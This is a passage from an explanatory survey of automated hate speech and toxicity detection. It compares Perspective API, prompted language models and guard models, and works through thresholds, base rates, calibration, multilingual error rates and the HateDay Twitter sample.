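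Perspective API also uses an encoder, but customers don't run the model themselves. They send in a comment and get back a toxicity score, plus scores for attributes such as insult and threat if they request them. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen et al., 2022) describes a model that takes in bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them. It doesn't use a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which works poorly on misspellings such as "id1ot", emojis, and words disguised to get past a filter. The training data contained 38 million labelled records and was heavily skewed towards English.

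A prompted language model receives a written instruction followed by the text, and responds with more text. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, asked for a T if the text needed flagging or an F if it was safe, and a hate speech rating from 1 to 10. The rating can serve as the score. A developer can also calculate a score from the probabilities behind the answer, if the company that runs the model makes them available. A language model generates text one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "T" has a probability of 0.72 and "F" has 0.18, ignoring all other tokens gives a score of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. This may not match the written rating, since a model that writes "8" isn't necessarily right eight times in ten.

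A guard model usually takes part of a conversation and a description of what counts as unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes a one-paragraph definition of safe and unsafe replies, a list of 27 categories, the user's message and the chatbot's reply. The definition settles some awkward cases. For example, a reply that refuses a dangerous request but then complies counts as unsafe.

The first version of HaloGuard generated a label as text. The second adds an encoder-style final layer to a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and computes a softmax score after every token of the reply, so the operator can stop a harmful reply before it is complete. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models of both kinds. They have a third label, "controversial", for texts whose safety depends on the context or on whose policy applies.

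The model that Lees and colleagues describe receives the 16-character sentence "You are an idiot" as 16 bytes. It turns each byte into a vector of 512 numbers, combines neighbouring vectors until about eight remain, and passes them through 24 layers. The final layer reduces the vector at the first position to a single number, z, which the logistic function converts into the score. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, gives the same sentence as an example that might score 0.8 for toxicity, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. For that score, z would have to be about 1.39.

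With a prompted model such as GPT-4o, the same sentence goes at the end of Fasching and Lelkes's instruction. The model splits the prompt into tokens and generates an answer, which might be "F,1". This would be correct for hate speech, because the sentence insults one person and mentions no protected group. But the instruction doesn't define hate speech, and the model is supposed to answer T if the text "needs flagging", so "T,2" would also be defensible. The sentence can therefore score 0.8 on Perspective and the minimum on GPT-4o without either score being wrong.

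### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser found in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) that neither prompting nor fine-tuning is better on every kind of test. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders (XLM-T and mDeBERTa) and prompted four fairly small language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Aya-101 and BloomZ-7B1). Their prompts ranged from a bare question to instructions that defined hate speech, asked for step-by-step reasoning or included a few labelled examples.

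For each of eight languages, they tested the classifiers on posts held back from the dataset that supplied the encoders' training examples. For all but Turkish, they also used HateCheck, a functional test made up of short sentences that check particular abilities, such as recognising negated hate. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each approach:

| Language | Ordinary posts, fine-tuned | Ordinary posts, prompted | Functional test, fine-tuned | Functional test, prompted |
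|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Portuguese | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Arabic | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Italian | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.93 | 0.82 | – | – |

Fine-tuning did better on ordinary posts in five languages, most clearly in Spanish and Turkish. Prompting was clearly ahead only in French. On the functional test, prompting did better in every language. The table shows the best results from many prompts but only two encoders, so a developer who has to choose a prompt in advance should expect somewhat lower scores from prompting than those in the table.

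Fine-tuned encoders have an advantage on the ordinary posts because the same annotators labelled their training and test data. The advantage disappears on HateCheck, whose sentences come from a different source. Ghorbanpour and colleagues conclude that large language models generalise better.

They are probably right, but the encoders' lowest scores also have a simpler explanation: the encoders had probably learned to flag almost nothing, because their datasets contained little hate speech. Roughly 70% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have a macro-F1 of 0.23. The encoders scored between 0.23 and 0.27 in Hindi, Arabic and French, the languages whose datasets contained the least hate speech (between 11% and 23%).

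Whether prompting can compete with fine-tuning also depends on the amount of labelled data. In Spanish, prompting was competitive only when the fine-tuned encoder had no more than 100 to 200 training examples. The limit was 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. A platform that has already moderated thousands of posts in a language has far more examples than that, but a small forum with a new rule may not.

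The comparison also mixes differences in model type and training, because the fine-tuned models were encoders and the prompted ones were larger models not trained on the datasets. Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025) fine-tuned both types in *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*. Llama-3.1 trained on 10% of the training data outperformed BERT-type encoders trained on all of it. Their test data included IndoHateMix, 11,725 posts from the Indian platform Koo in which Hindi–English code-switching is common. A developer with labelled data and enough computing power can therefore combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a large language model.

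The prompted models in the eight-language study are small by today's standards. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, has since caught up in at least one case, on Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic comments.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes tested how far different systems agree by giving seven of them the same artificial sentences. Each hostile sentence began with "All" or "Some", followed by one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hostile phrases. "All Boomers are too sensitive" is a mild example. Most sentences then continued with one of 70 endings. Some endings vaguely urged people to act before it is too late, while the most extreme called for extermination.

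The groups included races and religions, but also college students, white-collar workers, people who oppose vaccination, and Nazis. Some of the terms for them were slurs. This produced 958,500 hostile sentences, 7,668 for each group. Positive and neutral sentences, added as controls, brought the total to over 1.3 million.

The mean scores for the hostile sentences were very different:

| System | Type | Mean score |
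|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation endpoint | Moderation service | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large | Prompted model | 0.797 |
| DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted models | 0.583 to 0.714 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Moderation service | 0.583 to 0.714 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted model | 0.569 |
| Perspective API | Toxicity scorer | 0.514 |

The systems also spread their scores differently. The middle half of the scores from Mistral's endpoint spanned 0.014, so it rated nearly all the sentences as equally bad. The middle half from OpenAI's endpoint spanned 0.747, about three-quarters of the scale.

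The systems disagreed most about groups that fall outside most definitions of hate speech. Hostile sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.417 on OpenAI's. The systems agreed more closely on the most severe slur against Black people, for which Perspective gave the lowest average, 0.810, and two systems gave the maximum of 1.0.

Averaged over all seven systems, sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.822 and those about race 0.786, compared with 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Fasching and Lelkes take this as a sign that the systems detect hate against traditionally protected groups more readily. A good hate speech detector should produce some of this gap, since an insult to animal rights activists isn't hate speech under most definitions. Slurs probably account for some of the rest, since five of the eight terms in the sexual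 orientation category are slurs, judging by the published list of groups.

The control sentences tested how the systems score friendly statements. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems had mean scores below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Fasching and Lelkes call these mean scores false positive rates, but a mean of 0.1 could come from flagging one sentence in ten or from giving every sentence a score of 0.1, too low to flag any of them.

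Mistral's endpoint gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, and OpenAI's gave them 0.03. It isn't obvious which score is wrong, because many people would object to praise for the Klan.

Other control sentences put a slur into a positive statement, as in "All [slur] are great people". The mean score over all systems was 0.616 with the most severe slur against Black people, 0.526 with antisemitic slurs and 0.519 with homophobic slurs. For slurs against Black people, scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.018 to 0.142 with OpenAI's endpoint. It seems that the slur determined Claude's scores, and that the positive statement around it had more influence on the scores from OpenAI's endpoint. A person could also write such a sentence affectionately about their own group, but the systems received no information about the writer.

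Template sentences make it easy to change one word at a time, but they lack the irony, coded language and context of real posts. The data also had gaps because Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences containing slurs.

Fasching and Lelkes also tried ten different prompts on 1,000 sentences and found that each model's answers hardly changed, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9. By contrast, GPT-5.2's answers changed with the prompt's wording in the experiment by Hakimi and colleagues. The prompt probably matters less for blunt template sentences than for real political comments.

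### Why different scores need not mean different errors

Each system flags a sentence when its score reaches a threshold, and the thresholds differ, so the table of mean scores can't be read as a ranking from strictest to most lenient. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the pattern of decisions that OpenAI's endpoint flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. OpenAI's endpoint would therefore flag a sentence that it scored at 0.50, while Mistral's would accept one that it scored at 0.60.

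The scales differ as well. For each of the three prompted models with a published figure, the middle half of the scores spans a multiple of one ninth. This suggests that Fasching and Lelkes converted ratings from a 1–10 scale to a 0–1 scale. If so, GPT-4o's mean of 0.569 corresponds to a rating of about 6, where the instruction described 5 as moderate hate speech. Perspective's 0.514 is a toxicity score, which they treated as a hate speech score.

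They also compared each prompted model's T or F answers with its ratings, and found that the rating at which a model switched from F to T varied by group. Mistral Large switched at around 0.4 for sentences about Christians and above 0.6 for those with slurs against Black people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o switched near zero for some slurs, so they flagged almost every sentence containing them. But when a model accepts hardly any sentences, the data contain little evidence of where it switches.

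Measuring errors also requires correct labels, and no one labelled these sentences individually. "Some white-collar workers are too sensitive" was constructed to be hostile, but few people would call it hate speech. The high scores from Mistral's endpoint could mean that it missed less hate than the other systems or wrongly flagged more harmless sentences.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) does report errors for detectors tested on text generated by language models. OpenAI's endpoint performed best, with an F1 of 0.891, although its mean score in Fasching and Lelkes's experiment was unremarkable. The thresholds were chosen to maximise F1, so the result shows how well the scores can separate hate from other text under favourable conditions. Scores can also be useful without a good threshold. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), fine-tuned models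 consistently ranked hateful tweets near the top, which would help human moderators decide what to read first, even though fully automated removal would have made too many mistakes.

When two systems apply the same rule to the same post and reach opposite decisions, one of them is wrong, provided that the rule has only one correct answer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) comes close to this situation by giving several current models the same written policy. The models usually made the same decision. Agreement was lowest on moderated posts, where Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 scored 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. When two models disagreed, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. The correlation between the rules that Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 cited was 0.87 when their decisions matched and 0.48 when they didn't.

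Guard models often follow different rules, which makes their disagreements harder to interpret. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.60 between the guard models MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 when each is compared with Llama Guard. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and emphasize privacy and intellectual property. It can flag a sentence for revealing someone's address while another guard model correctly finds nothing hateful in it.

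*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that neither models trained for moderation nor general models were consistently better at judging posts that contain slurs. Both kinds agreed poorly with annotators, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30.

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared the kinds of mistakes made by heavily safety-trained language models and "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training. The safety-trained models were more accurate (69.0% versus 64.1%) and less likely to change their answers when told to adopt a political persona. The study compared models as companies deploy them, so safety training alone may not explain the gap.

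All the models had trouble with irony. Imitating a racist to mock him may produce a false positive, and sarcastic praise for a minority may produce a false negative. Accuracy also varied considerably with the group under attack, so a single overall figure can hide that accuracy is much lower for some groups than for others.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim also found that the models were so overconfident that their stated confidence was unreliable. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang et al., 2024) had earlier found that models' confidence scores clustered in a fixed range however difficult the dataset was, though the models it tested, LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo, are now very old.

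### Perspective API as a shared measuring tool

For most of the past decade, researchers who wanted comparable results used the same classifier, Perspective API. It was free and fast, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for judging other detectors, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure the toxicity of online discussions, and 29 to filter language models' training data. The other 18 were critiques. Jigsaw's engineering lead told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to check their models' output and remove harmful training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023).

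Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, often without announcing it, so researchers could not rely on it to give the same text the same score every time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. In 2020, 21,744 of the openings scored above 0.5. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023, only 11,676 did.

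Such changes can make a new language model look safer than an old one merely because a later version of Perspective scored its output. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had kept the original scores as it added new models. Rescoring the stored output when HELM was only about six months old changed the results for 13 of its 37 models, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language change, and the newer scores may well have been closer to human judgment. But customers could not keep using a particular version.

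The scores were also harder to interpret than Perspective's documentation suggested. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a score doesn't correspond to agreement between annotators. Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, but the share on a real forum is usually much smaller. The labels also differed slightly from the public definition of toxicity, because annotators could call a comment toxic for rudeness alone, even if it seemed unlikely to drive anyone away.

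Many researchers also used Perspective to measure things other than toxicity. One study compared its scores with human judgments of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best threshold, its F1 score was only 0.33.

Hartmann and colleagues are most concerned about circular evaluation. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high toxicity scores to a community's slang. A developer who uses it to filter training data removes much of that slang, so the resulting model seldom produces it. Perspective then gives the model low toxicity scores, which look like a success even though part of what the filter removed was harmless. Finding the mistake would take another source of judgments, such as human labels, because rescoring with Perspective would repeat it.

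Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective, including evidence of its failures, than competitors did about their own systems, so the amount of criticism doesn't prove that Perspective was worse than the alternatives. They also cite a test on real posts in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed academic models.

When Perspective closes at the end of 2026, customers will have to move to another tool without help from Jigsaw, and no one will be able to check old scores or score new texts with it. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains each text's record number and scores but not the text itself, which researchers will have to get from the original dataset. Hartmann and colleagues also ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and the guidelines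 it gave annotators.

They propose ten requirements for a successor, five of them technical:

- Every result should name the exact version of the model, dataset and measure behind it.
- The tool's makers should state what it measures and where that stops being valid.
- The tool should take account of who is speaking, who the target is and what came before.
- The score should reflect how far people agree about a text, instead of how confident the model is.
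- The makers should test every language separately and publish each result.

The other five concern governance:

- The tool should be open-source and independent of vendors and of the systems it evaluates.
- Outsiders should be able to inspect the model, the training data and the labelling guidelines.
- Affected communities should help define toxicity, and their disagreements should stay visible in the data.
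- Independent auditors should test the tool regularly, and the maintainers should publish what they changed in response.
- Funding should come from several institutions, so that the withdrawal of one doesn't end the service.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that customers use. Guard models such as Llama Guard can follow a written policy, but then whoever writes the policy sets the definition, and researchers rarely track versions of the policy.

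Some of the requirements also conflict with one another or with practical limits. Judging a comment in context means collecting more personal information about its author and its target, and publishing details about annotators could expose them too. Funding is also a problem, because a research grant usually ends long before a tool stops needing maintenance, and this one would need new tests and labels as people invent new insults.

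## Thresholds, base rates and what an error rate means

The threshold largely determines which mistakes a classifier makes. The share of its flags that are mistaken also depends on how rare violations are among the posts it classifies.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a day, of which 5,000, or 0.5%, are hateful. The table shows how one classifier might perform at three thresholds, with invented numbers:

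| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Hateful posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 6% | 150 | 59,700 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 500 | 19,900 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.3% | 2,000 | 2,985 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 wrongly flags almost 17,000 fewer acceptable posts but misses another 1,500 hateful ones. Lowering it to 0.3 catches 350 more hateful posts but wrongly flags almost 40,000 more acceptable ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier whose scores better separate hateful posts from acceptable ones.

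A model's default threshold can be a poor choice. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a model called Laya had a precision of 72.3% on HateXplain, so it was usually right when it flagged a post. But its recall was only 6.1%, which means it missed about 94% of the posts it should have flagged.

A word list also involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses, because adding words to it works like lowering a threshold. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a list of offensive words on English sentences, including harmless ones that superficially resemble hate. With very common words filtered out, the list flagged 52.7% of those harmless sentences and missed 60.7% of the hateful sentences that contained no slurs or swearing. Restoring the common words raised the first figure to 70.2% and lowered the second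 to 45.7%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

At the middle threshold, the classifier flags 4,500 hateful posts and 19,900 acceptable ones. Its precision is 4,500 / 24,400, or 18%. More than four in five flags are wrong, even though the classifier catches 90% of the hateful posts and flags only 2% of the acceptable ones.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The precision is the probability that a post is hateful, given that the classifier flagged it:

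P(hateful | flagged) = P(flagged | hateful) × P(hateful) / P(flagged)

A flagged post is either hateful or acceptable, so P(flagged) is the sum of two parts:

P(flagged) = P(flagged | hateful) × P(hateful) + P(flagged | acceptable) × P(acceptable)

P(flagged | hateful) is the recall, R. P(flagged | acceptable) is the false positive rate, f. P(hateful) is the base rate, r, the share of all posts that are hateful. Substituting these gives:

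precision = R·r / (R·r + f·(1 − r))

*PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of fraudulent websites, notes that precision always falls as the base rate falls if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Many test sets are balanced, meaning half of their texts are hateful. On such a set, this classifier's precision would be 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02), or 98%.

Now suppose the same classifier also handles a second language, where its recall is 60% and its false positive rate 4%, and that this language also has 1,000,000 posts a day with the same base rate:

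| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 19,900 | 39,800 |
| Precision on the platform | 18% | 7% |
| Precision on a balanced test set | 98% | 94% |

The system appears to work almost equally well in both languages on the balanced test, but on the platform it wrongly flags twice as many acceptable posts in the second language and misses four times as much hate speech.

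Before the classifier reads a post, the odds that it is hateful are 1 to 199. A flag multiplies these odds by R/f, the recall divided by the false positive rate. This ratio is 45 in the first language and 15 in the second, so the odds that a flagged post is hateful are about 1 to 4.4 and 1 to 13. For half of the flags in the first language to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45%.

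The base rate depends on which posts the classifier screens. If it screened only user-reported posts, and 20% of those were hateful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 92%. A platform's published precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which posts it covers.

The base rate also matters in training. *TWGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a guard model for Taiwan, one trained on data with the natural share of unsafe texts (7.2%) and the other on balanced data. The first had higher precision, a lower false positive rate and slightly lower recall.

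### Calibration and the cost of each mistake

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are violations. Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. To compute it, researchers sort the classifier's decisions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of decisions in its bin.

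Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, for six open language models. The test used about 1,400 English items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six models were overconfident. Calibration error ranged from 0.13 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless items, often with near certainty. These are small, older models. Hu could not measure calibration for OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini because the company doesn't reveal the probabilities behind the model's answers.

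A simple fix, called temperature scaling, is to divide the number z by a constant T before the logistic function converts it into a score. For each model, Hu chose the T that best fitted half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.85, to 9.0, which turns it into 0.62. Scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

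Temperature scaling didn't change any of the models' decisions, because dividing z by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5. It also keeps the texts in the same order. It would change decisions at any other threshold, which is useful if the operator wants a threshold of 0.2 to correspond to a real probability of 20%.

A classifier calibrated on data split evenly between hateful and acceptable posts will overestimate the probability of hate on a platform where hate is rare. On the balanced data, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a post is hateful are 9 to 1. If only 0.5% of the platform's posts are hateful, the same score means odds of 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%. A post would need a score above 0.995 to be more likely hateful than not. This assumes that the platform's hateful and acceptable posts each resemble their counterparts in the balanced data.

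Once the probabilities are right, the best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging an acceptable post, C_FN the cost of missing a hateful one, and p the probability that a particular post is hateful. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

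Rearranging gives the rule: flag the post when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a hateful post is as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, the threshold for flagging is a 0.5 probability that the post is hateful. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 0.2, and if a wrong flag is four times as bad, it is 0.8. How bad a wrong flag is depends on what happens to the post. Sending it to a moderator takes a little of the moderator's time, while removing it silences its author. A platform can therefore reasonably use a low threshold for review and a high one for automatic removal.

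The same reasoning applies to a whole day's flags. In the first language above, automatically removing every flagged post does more good than harm only if missing a hateful post is at least 4.4 times as bad as removing an acceptable one (19,900 / 4,500). In the second language, it has to be about 13 times as bad. No technical method can determine how bad each kind of error is, and people who disagree about free speech will judge this differently.

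Base rates and the weight given to each kind of mistake can also change which model is best. Hu found that Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest weighted error when harmful and harmless items were equally common and both kinds of mistake counted equally. When no more than 5% of items were harmful, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest, despite missing 54% of the harmful items, because it flagged only 10% of the harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B ranks first only if OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini is excluded, since that model, which Hu also tested, made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

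### One threshold for many languages

A global platform that applies one threshold everywhere treats languages equally only if a score means the same thing in each language.

The same threshold can produce different error rates in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier in eleven languages and found that its typical score on harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese, and missed 54% of the hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so the classifier would flag far fewer ordinary posts. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds online safety systems, though they didn't test its products.

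This classifier was close to chance at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones in every language. Separate thresholds could even out the errors between French and Portuguese, but within each language, a new threshold would mostly reduce missed hateful sentences by flagging more harmless ones, or the reverse.

Better models have a milder form of the problem. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested 25 recent open models that choose between fixed options, such as harmful and harmless, and attach a probability to each. Applications often act on an answer only if its probability is above a threshold. Du and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, then applied it to the same questions in 13 other languages. Accuracy among the accepted answers dropped to 92.6% on average and to 90.0% in Tamil, where the error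 rate was twice that in English. Across these languages, the models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy.

Most of the questions were unrelated to moderation, and accuracy fell much more on toxicity than it did on average. On one human-translated toxicity test, accuracy was 37 points lower in Swahili than in English and 20 points lower in Thai.

Du and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each language. With 500 labelled examples per language, accuracy among accepted answers returned to 94.9%, and with 200 it reached 94.7%. But the models could then answer fewer questions on their own, averaging 73% in languages other than English and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. People would have to handle the rest.

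A shared threshold can also leave people with more work in some languages, even when accuracy doesn't drop. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested gpt-6-luna on everyday requests to a digital assistant. The model handled 59% of English requests without help, but only 36% of Swahili and 27% of Javanese ones. Keeping errors within 5% required a threshold of 0.44 in one language and 0.94 in another.

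*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting the threshold for human review and budgeting for reviewers separately for each language. If the model passes too many texts to people, the paper advises collecting more training data instead of accepting less certain answers. The software must first identify the language, which is harder for low-resource languages.

Some differences in measured error rates between languages are due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and was tested on 100 texts per language, the best and worst results would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. With 400 texts per language, the expected gap would be 4.6 points.

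### What F1, macro-F1 and AUC conceal

F1 leaves out the acceptable posts that a classifier correctly lets through, so it changes with the base rate. In the first language above, it would be 0.94 on a balanced test set and 0.31 on the platform. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different shares of hate speech.

Like F1, macro-F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. In Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini had similar scores, 0.863 and 0.853, but different error rates. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% and missed 19%. Choosing between them therefore means deciding which kind of mistake is more acceptable.

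Because macro-F1 is an average, good results on common classes can offset bad results on rare ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that consults a library of past decisions. With equal numbers of cases for every label, its macro-F1 was 83.8%, and its recall on the worst label was 76.6%. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro-F1 fell to 69.3%, and recall on the worst label fell further, to 51.4%.

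Accuracy can be high even when a model misses most of the hateful posts. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o correctly classified 97.7% of 133 posts from the social network Bluesky, but it found only one of the three hateful posts and wrongly flagged a satirical post that mocked Islamophobia. Its F1 for the hateful class was 0.40, though three posts are far too few for a reliable estimate.

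AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well scores rank texts. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can't show whether the threshold in use is a bad one or whether two languages need different thresholds.

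AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either, which makes it useful for comparing datasets but misleading about what moderators will see. If the ROC curve is drawn as straight lines from the corners of the graph to the one known point, at 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, the first language's AUC is 0.94, although 82% of the flags are wrong. *Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning* (2025) avoids AUC as too optimistic when toxicity is rare. It instead uses the geometric mean of the shares of toxic and non-toxic cases that the model classifies correctly, but that doesn't depend on the base rate either and would also be 0.94 here.

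For rare violations, many researchers prefer average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that such measures, unlike AUC, depend on the base rate. A classifier that ranks texts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts, so the same score can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

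### HateDay: a random sample of one day on Twitter

Base rates and error rates on a real platform are hard to estimate from ordinary datasets, because their makers usually search for hateful posts. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a random sample of all tweets, excluding retweets, posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. It contains 240,000 tweets in twelve samples of 20,000. Eight samples each cover one language, and the other four cover India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where English was the main language on Twitter.

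Three trained annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, though most tweets were plainly neutral.

On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The share was 1.0% for tweets in German, 0.4% in English and 0.3% in Indonesian. By country, it was 1.7% in India, 0.3% in Nigeria and 0.2% in Kenya. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. Among hateful tweets, 66% of those in German targeted political groups, and 41% of those in India targeted religious groups, mostly Muslims.

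Tonneau and colleagues tested open-source hate speech classifiers, Perspective API's score for attacks on identity, and two small prompted models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. Average precision over all the models was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck.

The later study *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by much the same team, used larger samples from the same day, with 30,000 random tweets for each language or country. It also used a narrower definition of hate, taken from Twitter's own policy, which didn't protect political groups. The table gives average precision in percent. The first two columns use whichever classifier did best on HateDay, and the third uses the best one in the later study:

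| Sample | Academic datasets | HateDay | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 | 31 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 | 28 |
| German | 64.3 | 19.3 | 12 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 | 21 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 | 8 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 | 8 |
| English | 53–59 | 10.1 | 11 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | 6.5 | 2 |
| India | 61.9 | 42.9 | 28 |
| Nigeria | 65.7 | 30.9 | 5 |
| United States | 53–59 | 12.3 | 7 |
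| Kenya | 31.6 | 9.1 | 10 |

(The English and American ranges are there because Tonneau and colleagues give two figures for Perspective on the same academic data.)

European languages averaged 23.1% on HateDay, and the other three languages averaged 9.3%. English was among the worst, despite having the most labelled data. Tonneau and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance. Performance was higher where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. In English, for example, political hate was common on Twitter but rare in the datasets.

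Small differences in the table mean little. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, and the margin of error on the Arabic figure is 5.6 points either way. The fall in Nigeria is too large for sampling error alone to explain. HateDay's guidelines were partly based on the definition and instructions used to train the classifier that did best there in the first study, so changing the definition may have removed that classifier's advantage.

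The gap between HateCheck and HateDay scores exaggerates how much worse the classifiers are at recognising hate on Twitter. Random ranking would score about 70% on HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, but only about 0.7% on HateDay, where few tweets are. The classifiers' 9.4% on HateDay is about thirteen times the chance score. The low score is still a problem for a platform, which has to detect hate at that base rate.

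No classifier had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold on any of the twelve samples. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but attacked no group. Other false positives quoted hate, or were replies that annotators could not judge without the conversation. The hateful tweets that the classifiers ranked too low were more often political, and annotators had more often disagreed about them.

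Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B are now very old, but the later study also tested GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision, even though its instructions defined hate speech and excluded merely offensive posts.

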